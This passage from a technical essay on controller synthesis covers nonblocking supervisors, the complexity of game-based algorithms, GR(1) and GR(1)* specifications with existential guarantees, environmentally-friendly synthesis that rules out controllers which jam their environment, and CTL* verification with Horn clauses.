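The same approach works for a learning agent in a finite MDP. The agent's actions are controllable, but their random outcomes are not. If "go to the store" takes the robot to the ramp one time in a thousand, the supervisor disables that action. The agent can then learn with any reward, because every state it can reach has a path home that uses only permitted actions and carries no risk of a trap.

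Checking the supervisor rather than the learned policy matters here because the results can differ. In environment 1, a supervisor prevents the agent from entering room B but permits both "stay" and "back" in room A. The supervisor is nonblocking because "back" remains available, but policy 1 always stays, so on its own it would count as blocking.

#### A faster algorithm, and an apparent contradiction

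Ramadge and Wonham's algorithm may need as many backward searches as the plant has states. Hausmann, Jha and Piterman found a better upper bound on the running time in *Games for Efficient Supervisor Synthesis*. In the table, n is the number of states and e is the number of events. The last column omits constant factors.

| Method | Upper bound | With 10,000 states and 20 events |
|---|---|---|
| repeated backward searches | n²e | 2 billion |
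| an earlier translation into a game | n²e³ | 800 billion |
| Hausmann and colleagues | the larger of n² and ne | 100 million |

Hausmann and colleagues translate the problem into a Büchi game, in which a controller plays against an opponent and tries to use certain marked moves infinitely often. The winning condition is a linear-time property, much like GF home. They say this disproves a widely held belief that no linear condition could express nonblockingness in such games.

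The translation changes the system as well as the condition, so it does not contradict the theorem about AG EF home. Each state of the plant becomes two positions in the game. In the first, the opponent can either trigger an uncontrollable event or hand over to the controller. In the second, the controller can pick any event, including an uncontrollable one.

The marked moves are those where the opponent triggers an event itself and those between the two positions of a home state. If the opponent keeps triggering events forever, the controller wins automatically. If the opponent eventually stops, the controller picks every event from then on and wins by returning to a home state again and again. To win against every opponent, the controller therefore has to stay in states from which it could get home if the opponent cooperated. With the extra positions, a condition on single runs can replace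 a claim about what is possible, much as it can with strong fairness in model checking.

*Supervisory Controller Synthesis for Non-terminating Processes is an Obliging Game* (Majumdar and Schmuck, 2020) does something similar for plants that run forever and have omega-regular requirements. Thistle solved this problem in 1995 with complicated manipulations of automata. Majumdar and Schmuck translate it into obliging games, in which a player has to reach its own goal while always leaving the opponent a way to reach another one. They then translate these games into ordinary synthesis problems, which tools can solve by working with whole sets of states.

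### Synthesis with existential guarantees

Reactive synthesis starts from a temporal formula and builds a controller that satisfies it whatever the environment does. According to *Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation* (2026), synthesis from full LTL can take time doubly exponential in the length of the formula, so practical tools often handle only easier parts of the logic.

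One such part is GR(1), for which synthesis takes polynomial time. A GR(1) specification requires the system to meet each of its conditions infinitely often if the environment meets each of its own infinitely often. For the robot, the specification could be "if somebody keeps opening the dock door, the robot keeps coming home". *Parameterized Infinite-State Reactive Synthesis* (2025) describes the algorithm as three nested fixed-point computations. The number of times the algorithm works backwards one step from a set of states grows only quadratically.

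GR(1) is a fragment of LTL, so it cannot express the reset property. Amram, Maoz and Pistiner (2021) extend it with existential guarantees, which require certain behaviour to be possible. They point out that people often write requirements as use cases, which describe things that can happen. They prove that the extended language, GR(1)\*, can express guarantees that LTL cannot. Deciding whether a controller exists and building one have the same time complexity as for GR(1).

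An engineer who can use GR(1)\* can therefore get a possibility guarantee without giving up efficient synthesis. The guarantee's usefulness depends on whose choices it relies on. A synthesised controller usually has a fixed response to each situation, so the remaining choices belong to the environment. "The robot can get home" then means that the environment could behave in a way that brings it home, which is useful mainly if the environment includes a cooperative operator.

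#### Controllers that sabotage their own assumptions

GR(1) has another problem that calls for a branching-time condition. A specification of the form "if the environment does its part, the system does its part" is also true when the environment cannot do its part. A robot that must return home as long as somebody keeps opening the door could instead satisfy the specification by jamming the door.

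*Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis* (2019) rules out such controllers by requiring that, after every finite prefix of a run, the environment can still meet its own conditions. The jammed door violates this requirement because nobody can open it again. The requirement resembles machine closure, but it applies to the controller and the environment together.

The paper explains that this is a branching-time property, so no GR(1) or other omega-regular objective on the same game can express it. The paper's algorithm handles the property directly with four nested fixed-point computations, one more than ordinary GR(1) synthesis uses.

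#### Programs with infinitely many states

These game algorithms work best when the set of states is finite. *CTL∗ Verification and Synthesis using Existential Horn Clauses* (Carelli and Grumberg, 2024) proposes a method for infinite-state programs with CTL* requirements. An engineer can therefore write AG EF home directly, along with any LTL requirements.

One method translates the program and its requirement into logical rules called existential Horn clauses, and a solver then looks for a solution. The rules can state that a suitable next step exists and that a descent cannot go on forever, which are exactly the two conditions a proof with a distance function needs. As with Lamport's method, the hard part is finding the function.
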